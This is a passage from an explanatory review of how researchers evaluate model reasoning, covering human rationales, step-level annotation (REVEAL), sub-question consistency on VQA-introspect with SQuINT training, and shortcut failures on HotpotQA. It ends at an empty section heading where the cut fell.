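Before chains of thought, much of this research used *rationales*, the words in a text that a person highlights as the reason for a label. Researchers scored a program's highlights by how well they matched the human ones. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) asked how human highlights would score on the automatic tests that researchers apply to programs.

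There are two such tests, and both measure how far the model's confidence in its original prediction falls when it sees only part of the text:

- Sufficiency = 1 − (confidence on the full text − confidence on the highlighted words alone)
- Comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence on the text without the highlighted words

In both formulas, a negative difference counts as zero. Suppose a model is 90% confident that a review is positive. If it is 60% confident when it sees only the highlighted words, sufficiency is 1 − (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.7. If it is 50% confident when those words are removed, comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Highlights that capture what the model relies on should score high on both.

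Carton and colleagues ran the tests on six datasets, covering personal attacks on Wikipedia, film reviews (two datasets), reading comprehension, fact-checking and whether one sentence follows from another. They used four kinds of model, ranging from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that was the most accurate of the four. On five of the six datasets, the human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest, another simple model. Their comprehensiveness for RoBERTa was only 0.3 to 0.5. So the most accurate model's predictions were less closely tied to the words that people had picked out.

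Some low scores resulted from annotator mistakes. In one abusive comment, the annotator highlighted one insult but missed another, so the model could still recognize the attack after the researchers removed the highlighted words, and comprehensiveness was 0.001. In other cases, the problem was the model. For the sentences "A man sits on a couch" and "The man is laying down on the couch", the annotator highlighted "sits" and "laying", which are enough for a person to see the contradiction. The model's confidence fell sharply when it was given only those two words, and sufficiency was 0.002.

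The tests can also mislead when a comment contains no attack and the annotator highlights nothing. One such empty rationale got a sufficiency of 0.971 because the model predicts "no attack" by default. Carton and colleagues therefore recommend rescaling the scores against the model's prediction for an empty text.

The researchers also found that, on four of the six datasets, RoBERTa labelled texts more accurately from the highlighted words than from the full text, in some cases only after they had retrained it on highlights. People had often marked good evidence for the right label, even where their highlights poorly described what the model used. The researchers conclude that human rationales "may not be simply treated as gold standard".

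Yao and colleagues studied written explanations instead of highlights, and judged them by whether they help a model to answer. They fine-tuned (further trained) two small language models, T5 and BART, on five datasets in which people had explained the correct answers. They compared a model that never saw the explanations with one that saw them only at test time and one that saw them in both training and testing. T5 had the following accuracy:

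| Dataset | Task | No explanations | At test time only | In training and testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECQA | Commonsense questions | 57.2% | 74.6% | 98.9% |
| CoS-E v1.11 | Commonsense questions | 60.8% | 61.0% | 80.3% |
| CoS-E v1.0 | Commonsense questions | 69.5% | 64.5% | 87.8% |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 90.7% | 67.6% | 98.1% |
| ComVE | Which sentence defies common sense? | 88.0% | 52.7% | 94.9% |

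Human explanations made T5 worse on three of the five datasets when it had not been trained with them, and better on all five when it had. BART showed the same pattern. Yao and colleagues hypothesize that negation is partly responsible for the worse results, since many explanations in e-SNLI and ComVE describe what is not the case.

The large gains also need careful interpretation. People wrote these explanations knowing the correct answer, so an explanation can give it away. Consistent with this, models trained with explanations did worse than ordinary ones when the explanations were missing, and extra training examples hardly improved them. They had apparently learned to get the answer from the explanation. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the explanation describes how a person or model would reach the answer.

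In a preliminary test, the researchers trained T5 to imitate human explanations as well as give answers. Its accuracy fell from 69.5% to 64.6% on CoS-E v1.0 and from 57.2% to 51.3% on ECQA. The models tested are small by current standards, and the order of answer and explanation may matter, so the drop may not carry over to larger models.

### Judging each step instead of matching a reference

If the aim is to find out whether a chain is sound, people can judge its steps directly, without a reference explanation. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, built a dataset called REVEAL in this way. Three language models wrote chains for questions from four existing datasets, which included sports questions, questions that chain two facts together and rough estimates such as how much water a school uses in a week. Annotators then gave each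 step several labels:

- **Relevance:** whether the step helps to answer the question.
- **Type:** whether it states a fact about the world (an attribution step), draws an inference from earlier steps (a logical step) or does both.
- **Attribution:** whether a Wikipedia paragraph fully supports the fact, partly supports it, contradicts it or does neither.
- **Logic:** whether the inference follows from the question and the earlier steps.

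When annotators judge the logic, they assume the stated facts are true, so a chain that gets Texas's population wrong can still pass if it correctly compares that figure with California's. This separates what Lee and Hockenmaier call validity from what they call groundedness. Labelling steps also works when a problem has more than one correct solution, because annotators would accept both ways of working out 15 × 12.

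The main part of REVEAL has 704 questions, 1,002 chains and 3,360 steps, with five annotators for each judgement. Nearly all steps were relevant (98.6%), and 87.5% of the logical steps were correct. But 77.3% of the chains had at least one step that the evidence did not fully support, while 18.5% had a logical error. Only 200 chains passed on every step. Some unsupported steps were still true. Jacovi and colleagues checked 40 of them and found that 21 were true, and that the search had often found the wrong paragraph or one that needed extra background knowledge.

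The annotators often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.49 for attribution and 0.46 for logic, both below the 0.67 that researchers commonly want as a minimum. The logic score may be low partly because most steps were correct, which makes chance agreement high and leaves little room to exceed it. Still, 18% of all the chains collected had at least one step on which no three of the five annotators chose the same label. The researchers moved these 224 chains to a separate set and did not use them to test automatic checkers.

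They then looked at why annotators had split on these steps:

| Kind of step | Disputed steps | Most common sources of disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution | 199 | Background knowledge (26%), the definitions of the labels (24%) |
| Logical | 52 | Calculations or units (42%), unclear references (31%), an error in an earlier step (29%) |

In many of these disputes, both sides have good reasons. Suppose a step mentions the Association for Computing Machinery and the Wikipedia paragraph mentions only "ACM". An annotator who knows the abbreviation may mark the step as supported, while one who goes strictly by the paragraph may not. A majority vote would record only one of these judgments. The researchers think that clearer instructions and annotators who know the subject would remove some of the disagreement.

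Longer chains would be more likely to contain a disputed step. About 250 of the roughly 4,200 steps in the whole collection were in dispute, or about 6%. If this rate held and disputes were independent, a chain of 50 steps would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one. The chains in REVEAL average between three and four steps, but models that reason at length write far more than 50.

Language models could not reliably replace the annotators. Google's PaLM 2, the best model Jacovi and colleagues tried, scored 77.6 out of 100 at judging logical steps, on a measure that weights correct and incorrect steps equally. All the prompted models leaned towards calling steps correct. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but this dataset can test them only on the steps on which people mostly agreed.

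### Where human keys work best

Human explanations work best as an answer key where fixed rules determine whether a step is valid. In arithmetic, a program can check that 15 × 10 = 150, 15 × 2 = 30 and 150 + 30 = 180. It can check other routes to 180 just as easily, and it will reject 150 + 30 = 170 whoever wrote it. A person's worked solution can therefore be trusted even if she didn't actually work that way, because anyone can verify it. Formal logic allows the same kind of check. In mathematics more widely, researchers have also collected large sets of human labels for individual steps.

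A single reference solution can be the right key if the task prescribes the method. If a school exercise tells pupils to multiply by the tens and the units separately, then 150 and 30 are part of the correct answer, and a pupil who writes 60 × 3 has not used the required method.

Checking a chain's arithmetic doesn't show whether it set up the right calculation. Wei and colleagues found a chain that multiplied hours by a wage instead of by weeks, and a program checking the arithmetic would accept its equation, 15 × 30 = 450. Someone has to read the problem to see that the equation doesn't belong there, and the REVEAL annotators disagreed on this kind of judgement for questions about hours, units and rough quantities.

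## VQA-introspect: sub-questions people wrote about images

Benchmark builders can ask people which simpler questions lead up to an answer, instead of asking them to explain it, and then put those questions to the model. Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020) did this in *SQuINTing at VQA Models* for visual question answering (VQA), in which a model gives a short answer to a question about a photograph. Their dataset, VQA-introspect, has about 238,000 sub-questions that people wrote.

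In the researchers' main example, the photograph shows yellow bananas and the question is "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?" The model correctly answers yes. But when asked whether the bananas are mostly green or yellow, it answers green. Green bananas usually aren't ripe, so the researchers suspect that the model got the first answer right for the wrong reason.

The models in this study don't write out reasoning steps, so the benchmark can't show whether a chain of thought is sound. Selvaraju and colleagues chose sub-questions partly because a person's written explanation is hard to use as an answer key for a model that doesn't explain itself, while any model that can attempt the main question can also attempt the sub-questions.

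### Separating reasoning from perception

Selvaraju and colleagues first divided the questions in an existing VQA dataset into two kinds. People can answer a *perception question*, such as "Is this a banana?", by recognizing things like an object, its colour or position, a word on a sign or a simple activity in the picture. A *reasoning question*, such as "Is this a healthy food?", also needs logic or knowledge about the world. Reasoning questions aren't always harder. Counting the round yellow objects to the right of the smallest square one is perception under this definition, and it is arguably harder than judging whether a banana is ripe.

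To find the reasoning questions, the researchers wrote rules that removed typical perception questions by their wording. One rule removed questions that start with "How many" and another removed questions that contain the word "color", each covering about 11% of the dataset. The full set of rules left 18% of the questions, and for 89% of those, at least two of three paid workers agreed that the question required reasoning. The researchers then dropped questions whose answers people disagreed about, which left about 13% of the original dataset.

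The researchers gave workers a short test on telling the two kinds of question apart, and 540 passed. They read trial sub-questions from this group and kept 144 people. Three of these workers wrote sub-questions for each main question. The researchers showed them the question with its answer and asked them to add all the perception questions, with short answers, needed to answer it. Without duplicates, this gave an average of 3.1 sub-questions per main question. The training part has 166,927 sub-questions for 55,799 main questions, and the testing part has 71,714 for 21,677.

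Here are some of the randomly sampled examples that Selvaraju and colleagues print:

| Main question | Sub-questions and reference answers |
| --- | --- |
| Has the pizza cutter been used yet? (No) | Is the pizza cut? (No) |
| Is this a happy couple? (Yes) | Are the people smiling? (Yes) Did the couple just get married? (Yes) |
| Are the animals in their natural habitat? (Yes) | Is the bear in a zoo? (No) Is the bear in water? (Yes) |
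| Is the cat a tabby? (No) | What is the color of the cat? (Black) What color is the cat? (Yes) |

The sub-questions vary in quality. The pizza question is directly relevant, but the couple could be newly married and still unhappy. The last reference answer for the cat is wrong, so a model that answered "black" would not match it. Some sets are also repetitive. For a giraffe that may be at a zoo, the workers asked whether it is fenced in, whether there is a fence and whether a fence is around it.

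### Sufficient or necessary

In a separate check, at least two of three workers agreed for 87.8% of the sub-questions that they were perception questions. To test whether the sub-questions were relevant to the main question, Selvaraju and colleagues showed workers the sub-questions and their answers, but not the photograph, and asked them the main question. A majority of the three workers answered correctly for 89.3% of the main questions, compared with 52% when other workers saw neither the photograph nor the sub-questions. For yes/no questions alone, the figures were 95.4% and 58%.

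This is good evidence that the sub-questions are *sufficient*, meaning that their combined answers, with ordinary background knowledge, are usually enough to work out the main answer. It doesn't show that any of them is *necessary*, meaning that nobody could work out the main answer without it. Selvaraju and colleagues asked the workers for necessary questions but didn't test whether the questions were, because a worker would have to think of every possible way to answer the main question, which they considered "too hard".

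One weakness of the sufficiency result is that a sub-question can pass the test by restating the main question. Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman (2023) used the same dataset in *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency*, and their supplementary examples include "Are the bananas ripe?" with the sub-question "Are the bananas ready to be eaten?" and "Is the ground damp?" with "Is the ground wet?" Answering these sub-questions answers the main question without breaking the reasoning into steps.

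The workers also saw all the sub-questions for a photograph at once, so the test doesn't show that any single one is enough to answer the main question. In one of Selvaraju and colleagues' examples, the main question is whether an airplane is taking off or landing, and one sub-question is whether its wheels are out. An airplane's wheels are out both just after take-off and just before landing, so someone who knew only that they were out would still have to guess.

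Tascon-Morales and colleagues studied how individual sub-questions relate to their main questions. They turned questions and answers into statements, so "Is it winter?" with the answer "Yes" became "It is winter". They labelled 2,000 pairs of yes/no questions by hand according to which statement implies the other. The table gives their figures, with the main question first, as in their printed examples. I matched the figures with pairs that fit each relation.

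| Relation | Share of pairs | A pair that fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sub-answer implies the main answer | 60% | The birds are eating, so they are alive |
| Each implies the other | 17% | The pizza is vegetarian, and it has no meat on it |
| Neither implies the other | 12% | The meal is nutritious, and it isn't high in calories |
| The main answer implies the sub-answer | 11% | The dish is vegan, so it has no meat |

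On this reading, a right main answer contradicts a wrong sub-answer in only 28% of pairs (17% + 11%). If a model answers that the birds are alive and that they aren't eating, the second answer may be wrong, but it doesn't contradict the first. The labels cover only yes/no questions, so the share may differ for the rest of the dataset.

### Four outcomes and a consistency score

Selvaraju and colleagues score each main question together with one of its sub-questions, which gives four possible outcomes. They tested Pythia, the model that won a VQA competition in 2018:

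| Outcome | Share of pairs | How Selvaraju and colleagues read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 50.05% | Fits good reasoning, but doesn't prove that the model used the sub-answer |
| Only the main question right | 19.73% | A perception failure, and probably a shortcut or a lucky guess |
| Only the sub-question right | 17.40% | A clear reasoning failure |
| Both wrong | 12.83% | The perception failure may explain the wrong main answer, so no verdict on reasoning |

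*Consistency* is the share of correctly answered main questions for which the model also gets the sub-question right. For Pythia, this is 50.05 / (50.05 + 19.73) = 71.73%. In the remaining 28.27% of cases, Pythia gets the main question right and the sub-question wrong, as it did with the bananas. For 9.02% of the main questions it answers correctly, it gets every sub-question wrong. Selvaraju and colleagues see this as a sign of severe perception problems that the model gets around with shortcuts, such as learning which answers are common.

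Selvaraju and colleagues also give other reasons a model might get the main question right and a sub-question wrong. It may have judged the bananas ripe by their black spots, which no sub-question asked about. This is another case of several good ways to reach one answer, and here it can directly lower the consistency score of a model that reasoned well but in a way the workers didn't think of. The model may also have registered the colour and used it, but failed to connect it with the word "yellow" or misunderstood the sub-question. The researchers still think a shortcut or luck is more likely than reasoning from the black spots, which may be true of Pythia, but they don't test it.

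They call the opposite case, in which the model gets only the sub-question right, a clear reasoning failure, which is too strong. They had checked that the sub-questions are sufficient to answer the main question, but they checked whole sets, and the score uses one sub-question at a time. A model that knows the airplane's wheels are out and wrongly says it is landing may have missed something else in the photograph, such as which way the nose is pointing.

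The consistency score assumes that the sub-answers are necessary for the main answer, which nobody had checked. Tascon-Morales and colleagues criticize the score for assuming that the sub-questions are sufficient, but they define a model as inconsistent when it accepts one statement and rejects another that the first implies. By that definition, a right main answer with a wrong sub-answer is inconsistent only if the main answer implies the sub-answer.

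### How high would consistency be by chance?

Pythia's consistency of 71.73% is only 4.28 percentage points higher than it would be if its answers to the two questions were unrelated. It gets 50.05% + 17.40% = 67.45% of the sub-questions right overall. If getting the main question right made no difference, it would also get 67.45% of the sub-questions right among the pairs with a correct main answer, and that would be its consistency.

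Pythia gets both questions right in 50 of every 100 pairs, compared with about 47 expected by chance. With the same accuracy on each kind of question, its consistency could have ranged from 53%, if its successes on the two overlapped as little as possible, to 97%, if they overlapped as much as possible. Its actual consistency is much closer to the level expected by chance than to 97%.

The two answers are still related. Pythia gets 71.7% of the sub-questions right when it gets the main question right, and 57.6% when it gets the main question wrong. It may be using the facts in the sub-questions to answer the main question. But a dark or cluttered photograph would make both questions harder, and this alone would produce a gap, so the score isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

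The small margin supports part of what Selvaraju and colleagues say. If Pythia regularly worked out ripeness from colour, its mistakes about colour should often lead to mistakes about ripeness, and the two answers should be more closely connected than they are. Still, a sub-question that is unnecessary or has a wrong reference answer would weaken the connection even for a model that reasons well.

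### SQuINT training

Selvaraju and colleagues also used the sub-questions to train Pythia, with a method they call Sub-Question Importance-aware Network Tuning (SQuINT). Pythia uses *attention*, which means it gives each region of the photograph a weight and relies more on the regions with high weights. In one example, when the question is whether a man is airborne, Pythia focuses on somewhat irrelevant regions and wrongly answers no. When the question is whether his feet are on the ground, it focuses on his feet. SQuINT is meant to make the model focus on the feet for both questions.

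The training penalizes three things:

- a difference between the attention weights for the main question and those for the sub-question,
- a wrong answer to the main question when the model uses the weights for the sub-question, and
- a wrong answer to the sub-question.

After training, the model answers main questions without seeing any sub-questions. For comparison, the researchers also trained a version of Pythia on the sub-questions without the attention penalty. Their results are below, along with the chance baseline and margin that follow from them:

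| | Pythia | Trained on sub-questions | Trained with SQuINT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main questions right | 69.61% | 69.64% | 69.88% |
| Consistency | 71.73% | 76.20% | 76.84% |
| Sub-questions right (the chance baseline) | 67.45% | 72.61% | 73.24% |
| Margin over the baseline, in points | 4.28 | 3.59 | 3.60 |
| Consistency on balanced sub-questions | 75.67% | 74.58% | 75.76% |

SQuINT raises consistency by about five points, and Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that we should be more confident that the model learned the necessary concepts. But it also raises sub-question accuracy by nearly six points, so consistency's margin over chance doesn't grow. We would see the same pattern if the model had only become better at sub-questions, without connecting them to the main questions any more than before.

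The last row of the table supports the same conclusion. Selvaraju and colleagues also measured consistency on a balanced selection of sub-questions, to check that models weren't gaining consistency by exploiting biases in the data. On this selection, SQuINT raises consistency by less than a tenth of a point.

The conference version of *SQuINTing at VQA Models* (2020), which used a smaller dataset and trained Pythia on older data, has somewhat better results. SQuINT raises the margin over chance from 3.7 points to 4.3 and balanced consistency from 69.57% to 75.26%. But training on the sub-questions without the attention penalty does slightly better than SQuINT on both measures. In both versions of the paper, the margin changes by less than a point, up or down, which is little evidence that the training changed how the model reasons.

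SQuINT is useful because it makes the model better at perception questions with no real loss on the main ones. The baseline also leaves open whether the model reasons differently, because the margin could stay steady even if the reasoning changed in a way the score is too crude to detect. Selvaraju and colleagues also report that the correlation between the model's attention for main questions and for sub-questions rises from 0.71 to 0.75 with SQuINT, but stays at 0.71 without the attention penalty. This shows that the penalty makes the model's attention more similar across the two kinds of question, but not that its answers depend on the regions it now attends to.

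Tascon-Morales and colleagues tried SQuINT on a different model, BAN, with a score that counts contradictions only when one statement implies the other. They trained a language model on their hand labels to predict these implications for the rest of the dataset, with about 79% accuracy. BAN's consistency was 69.45% without SQuINT and 69.87% with it, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. Their own training method did slightly better, at 70.38%.

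They also show how easy it is to raise consistency without improving a model. With a stronger model, LXMERT, they took each pair of contradictory yes/no answers and reversed the second one. Consistency rose from 76.24% to 87.56%, while accuracy fell from 75.10% to 65.82%. Reversing either answer removes the contradiction, and the rule often reversed the correct one. A consistency score therefore means little without the accuracy on both kinds of question.

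### Later uses

Nobody appears to have published consistency scores on VQA-introspect for current vision-language models, general-purpose models that accept both images and text. Researchers have mostly used the dataset as a source of questions or training material. *VQA-Introspect with Logical Relations* (2023) re-releases the dataset with the predicted relation between each yes/no sub-question and its main question. *Instruction-tuned Self-Questioning Framework for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) includes it in experiments where a model receives sub-questions and their answers before answering the main question and is told to ignore any that aren't useful.

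In *Visual Question Decomposition on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how well models write their own sub-questions. They picked 100 questions from VQA-introspect by hand because many of its main questions are simple enough to answer without decomposition. This is another reason for caution about the consistency score, since a model that can tell directly from the image that a street is busy doesn't need to answer a sub-question about the traffic first.

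The paired design has lasted better than the dataset. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2025) took 150 visual puzzles from intelligence tests and wrote a perception question for each, such as how many triangles are in the figure. Like Selvaraju and colleagues, they found that models sometimes solve a puzzle but fail the perception question about it. They also read the written reasoning of the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 41% of the puzzles. Of its correct answers, 29% had a perception error in the reasoning, and only 54.8% had no errors of any kind.

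That is about 18 of 62 correct answers, so the percentages are rough, and the model dates from 2024. The 29% also isn't comparable with Pythia's 28%, because it counts errors in the text the model wrote, while Pythia's figure counts wrong replies to separate questions. Unlike a wrong reply in VQA-introspect, a misread shape in the reasoning is at least part of the explanation the model gave for its answer.

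Two papers from autumn 2026 address what a consistency score leaves out. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) evaluates a model's reasoning by whether its final answer follows from the evidence it extracted from the image, even if that evidence is wrong. Suppose a model sees the yellow bananas as green and says that they aren't ripe. Selvaraju and colleagues would record two wrong answers and make no judgement about its reasoning. Under the 2026 paper's definition, the model misperceived the bananas but reasoned correctly from what it saw. To apply this definition, a researcher has to know what evidence the model extracted and how it got from that evidence to its answer.

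*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) argues that earlier consistency checks show that two related answers disagree, but not which one is wrong or why. Its benchmark, BedBench, has questions about coloured blocks, and the number of blocks of each colour determines the answers to some of the other questions. The researchers gave a fine-tuned model its own counts as text and asked it one of those other questions. When the counts were correct, the model almost always answered correctly. When it answered the same question directly from the image, its answer often disagreed with its counts. The model could therefore do the reasoning step, but apparently didn't rely on those counts when answering from the image.

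## HotpotQA: sub-questions cut from two-step questions

Selvaraju and colleagues checked that the answers to their sub-questions were enough to work out the main answer, but not that they were necessary. Other datasets are designed so that the main question requires intermediate answers. Answering a *multi-hop question* requires chaining together two or more facts, usually from different documents, so a system that answers it as intended should know the intermediate fact. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) tested whether this holds for HotpotQA, a large dataset of such questions, in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*

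### Bridge questions

To build *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asked for questions that needed both, collecting about 113,000. For most questions, the opening paragraph of one article linked to the other. Their example is "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" A reader has to identify Thom Yorke and then find his birthday. Thom Yorke is the *bridge entity*, which connects the two paragraphs, and a question built this way is a *bridge question*. The other questions compare two things, such as how many teams each of two basketball players has played for.

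In the version of the test relevant here, a system receives ten paragraphs with each question. Two are the gold paragraphs, the ones the worker saw. The other eight are distractors, which a program picks because they share words with the question. The system answers yes or no, or copies a phrase from the text.

Workers also marked the sentences that support each answer, which Yang and colleagues hoped would make systems' answers explainable. But these sentences are unordered and don't come with an intermediate answer. Tang and colleagues argue that the supporting sentences aren't enough to explain why a system chose its answer, and they wanted to test each step separately.

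### Cutting the question in two

They first split each question with a program from DecompRC, a question-answering system that Min, Zhong and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring*. A model trained on 400 annotated questions predicts where to cut the question, and hand-written rules turn the pieces into two sub-questions.

The answer to the first sub-question should be the bridge entity, which a second program finds from the titles of the two gold paragraphs. If only one title appears in the other paragraph, that title is the bridge entity. If both do, the program takes the one that is missing from the question and the answer. If neither does, it takes the title that overlaps more with the other paragraph's text. The program then puts the bridge entity into the second sub-question, which has the same answer as the main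 question.

In one example, the main question asks in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York police detective. The answer is 1999. The splitting program produced "Which movie starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York Police detective?", and a human checker corrected the grammar. The final sub-questions are:

- Which movie stars Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York Police detective? (*End of Days*)
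- What year did Guns N Roses perform a promo for End of Days? (1999)

The checkers worked from the main question, its answer, the sub-questions with their answers, and the two gold paragraphs. They dropped main questions that had a wrong answer or didn't need two steps, and corrected faulty sub-questions and sub-answers. This left 1,000 items.

The model in the example answers the main question correctly, giving 1999 as the year of the film's promo, but it can't identify the film. When asked only for the film, it answers *True Lies*, a 1994 Schwarzenegger film described in one of the distractor paragraphs. When the question names *End of Days*, it answers 1999 again.

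### How often the steps fail

Tang and colleagues tested three of the best published systems. DecompRC splits a question in several ways, answers the parts with a model that reads one paragraph at a time, and picks the most promising result. DFGN links the names in the paragraphs into a network and passes information through it, starting from the names in the question. CogQA learns to identify the title of the next article to read.

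The researchers first required a system's answer to match the reference exactly. They found that this rejected many good answers, such as "1986 to 2013" where the reference was "from 1986 to 2013". They therefore added a looser rule based on F1, a score for shared words that combines two proportions:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the words in the system's answer that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the system's answer. Here precision is 3/3 and recall is 3/4, so F1 is 0.86. Under the looser rule, an answer counts as correct if F1 is above 0.8, or if it is above 0.6 and one phrase contains the other.

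The table shows how often a system got the main question right but at least one sub-question wrong. The figures for the looser rule are calculated from the counts that Tang and colleagues report.

| | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main questions right, exact match | 58.1% | 63.1% | 53.2% |
| Share of these with a failed sub-question | 60.4% | 50.4% | 49.8% |
| Main questions right, looser match | 71.1% | 77.0% | 66.9% |
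| Share of these with a failed sub-question | 48.9% | 38.4% | 38.9% |

The choice of rule changes the failure rate by 11 or 12 points. A strict rule raises this rate because a system has to produce two more acceptable phrases after it gets the main question right, and either can be marked wrong over a missing word. But the looser rule accepts "New York" for "New York City", even if the system took the phrase from a sentence about the state. It also rejects "the company Mondelez International" for "Mondelez International, Inc.", which Tang and colleagues list as deserving credit, because F1 is only 0.67 even if we ignore "the", and neither phrase contains the other.

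Under either rule, the systems got at least one sub-question wrong for more than a third of the main questions they answered correctly. Tang and colleagues conclude that the systems learned to answer without going through the intended steps.

### Does knowing the bridge entity help?

A failure rate doesn't show whether the steps matter to the main answer. For that, we can compare, as for Pythia, how often a system finds the bridge entity when it gets the main question right and when it gets it wrong. These figures also follow from the printed counts:

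| First sub-question right, when the main answer is… | Right (exact) | Wrong (exact) | Right (looser) | Wrong (looser) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DFGN | 56.3% | 52.3% | 67.8% | 56.4% |
| DecompRC | 61.0% | 58.5% | 72.6% | 65.7% |
| CogQA | 61.1% | 55.8% | 70.3% | 59.5% |

Under exact match, DFGN names the bridge entity almost as often when it gets the main question wrong as when it gets it right. The four-point difference could easily be chance at these sample sizes. In the terms used for VQA-introspect, DFGN's consistency on the first sub-question is only 1.7 points above the chance baseline. We would expect this from a system that usually finds the final answer by a *shortcut*, a route that skips the intended reasoning, because it wouldn't need to identify the bridge entity.

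The looser rule weakens this evidence, because DFGN's gap grows to 11 points, which is too large to dismiss as chance. The gap grows partly because exact match had put 130 acceptable main answers in the "wrong" group, almost a third of that group, which blurred the comparison. DFGN's two answers are therefore related, but not closely. Under the looser rule, it still answers about 65% of main questions correctly when it fails the first sub-question, compared with 75% when it gets it right. As with Pythia, some of this difference may come from items that are harder throughout.

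The second sub-question looks much more closely tied to the main question. Under exact match, DFGN answers the second sub-question correctly for 70.4% of the main questions it gets right and for only 20.0% of the others. But this proves little, because the two questions have the same answer and share most of their words. A system that finds 1999 by looking near "Guns N' Roses" can do the same for both questions, whether or not the question names the film. Tang and colleagues noticed that, in the failures they read, the words of the second sub-question closely resembled the words around the answer.

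### Other evidence of shortcuts

Three groups had already found shortcuts in HotpotQA by different methods. In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) built a model that scores each sentence against the question without seeing any other sentence, so it can't combine facts across sentences. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for random picking. The same model reached 88.0% on SQuAD, whose questions rarely need more than one step. Chen and Durrett warn that the method may overestimate shortcuts, since a sentence can contain several plausible answers that can be told apart only by reading the rest of the text.

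One of their examples asks for the city where the hotel company of the Oberoi family has its head office. The intended reasoning goes from the family to the Oberoi Group and then to Delhi. But the sentence that contains "Delhi" also contains "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office", so a model can find the answer by matching words.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, did something similar with whole paragraphs. Their model, based on Google's language model BERT, reads each paragraph alone and takes the answer from the one that seems most likely to contain it. Its F1 score was 67.1 out of 100, close to the 69.8 of the best system then on the leaderboard. When they cut each question down to its question word and the next four words, the model still scored 52.1.

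They also removed one gold paragraph and gave 200 bridge questions to graduate students. The students scored 82.1 F1, compared with 87.4 for a different group who had all ten paragraphs. The researchers then sorted 100 bridge questions by what a reader needed to answer them:

| What the question needs | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both steps | 27% | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught, when several universities appear in the paragraphs |
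| One step, because the distractors are weak | 35% | The former name of the animal that a reserve protects, when only one paragraph is about an animal |
| One step, because part of the question is redundant | 26% | The founder of Kaiser Ventures, with extra details about him |
| One step, in a question that was never really two | 8% | The release date of an album |

The remaining 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers. Yang and colleagues had judged that only 6 of the 100 HotpotQA questions they examined could be answered from one paragraph. One reason Min, Wallace and colleagues found more such questions is that they took the distractors into account. For example, a question that asks for an animal may require two steps in principle, but it is easy to answer in one if only one of the ten paragraphs mentions an animal.

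This also matters for Tang and colleagues' 1,000 items. Their checkers removed questions that didn't need two steps, but they saw only the gold paragraphs, so they could not have noticed when weak distractors made a question easy.

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found a shortcut in 26 of the 50 bridge questions they sampled. One question asks what a football statistics body voted the father of Kasper Schmeichel to be in 1992. The reader should first identify Peter Schmeichel, then find that the body voted him World's Best Goalkeeper. But the reader can skip the first step and find the answer using only the words "voted" and "1992" and the name of the body. Jiang and Bansal then tried to block such shortcuts to see how this affected a system's score.

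To block this route, the researchers copied the answer paragraph and, in the copy, changed "Goalkeeper" to "Defender" and replaced the names that tied it to the Schmeichels. A reader who only matches words now finds two candidates, but following both steps still leads to the correct answer. The researchers checked 50 altered examples and found no fake answer that contradicted the real one.

Adding the paragraphs lowered a strong system's exact-match score from 42.3% to 26.7%, and 96.3% of the newly wrong answers included text from one of them. The drop understates the effect on bridge questions, because about a fifth of the test consists of comparison questions, which the researchers left unchanged. Training on altered paragraphs brought the score back up to 37.7%. *Ask to Understand* (2022) reports that DFGN, one of the systems that Tang and colleagues tested, also did significantly worse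 on this altered data.

In *Dynamically Fused Graph Network for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Xiao, Qu and colleagues (2019) designed DFGN to imitate a person who moves from one name to the next, with one processing block for each step. Removing a single block lowered its F1 by about 1.5 points, and they took this as a sign of how much multi-hop reasoning matters. But removing both blocks lowered F1 only from 69.2 to 67.1, so the system was finding most of its answers some other way.

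### Why better distractors are hard to make

Jiang and Bansal advise writing questions without too much detail in the final step, so that fewer words match the text around the answer. Their good example asks which government position an actress held, where the first step is to identify her from a film role. Min, Wallace and colleagues use the same question as an example of a shortcut, because only one actress in the ten paragraphs has a government position. Removing matching words doesn't prevent a shortcut when the answer can be identified by its type.

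Min, Wallace and colleagues also replaced the distractors with paragraphs chosen to mislead their own model. Its score dropped from 67.1 to 46.8 F1, but rose to 60.1 after training on similar distractors. The model still couldn't combine information from different paragraphs, so it had apparently learned other shortcuts.

Later datasets tried to fix the problem by changing the questions. A model limited to single steps scored 8.7 F1 points lower on the dataset from *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) than on HotpotQA, and researchers built MuSiQue to resist shortcuts. HotpotQA is still in use. *KGCaRe* (2026) evaluates question-answering methods on 500 HotpotQA questions, drawn from a set that the paper describes as consisting entirely of hard multi-hop questions.

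### Did the wording cause the failures?

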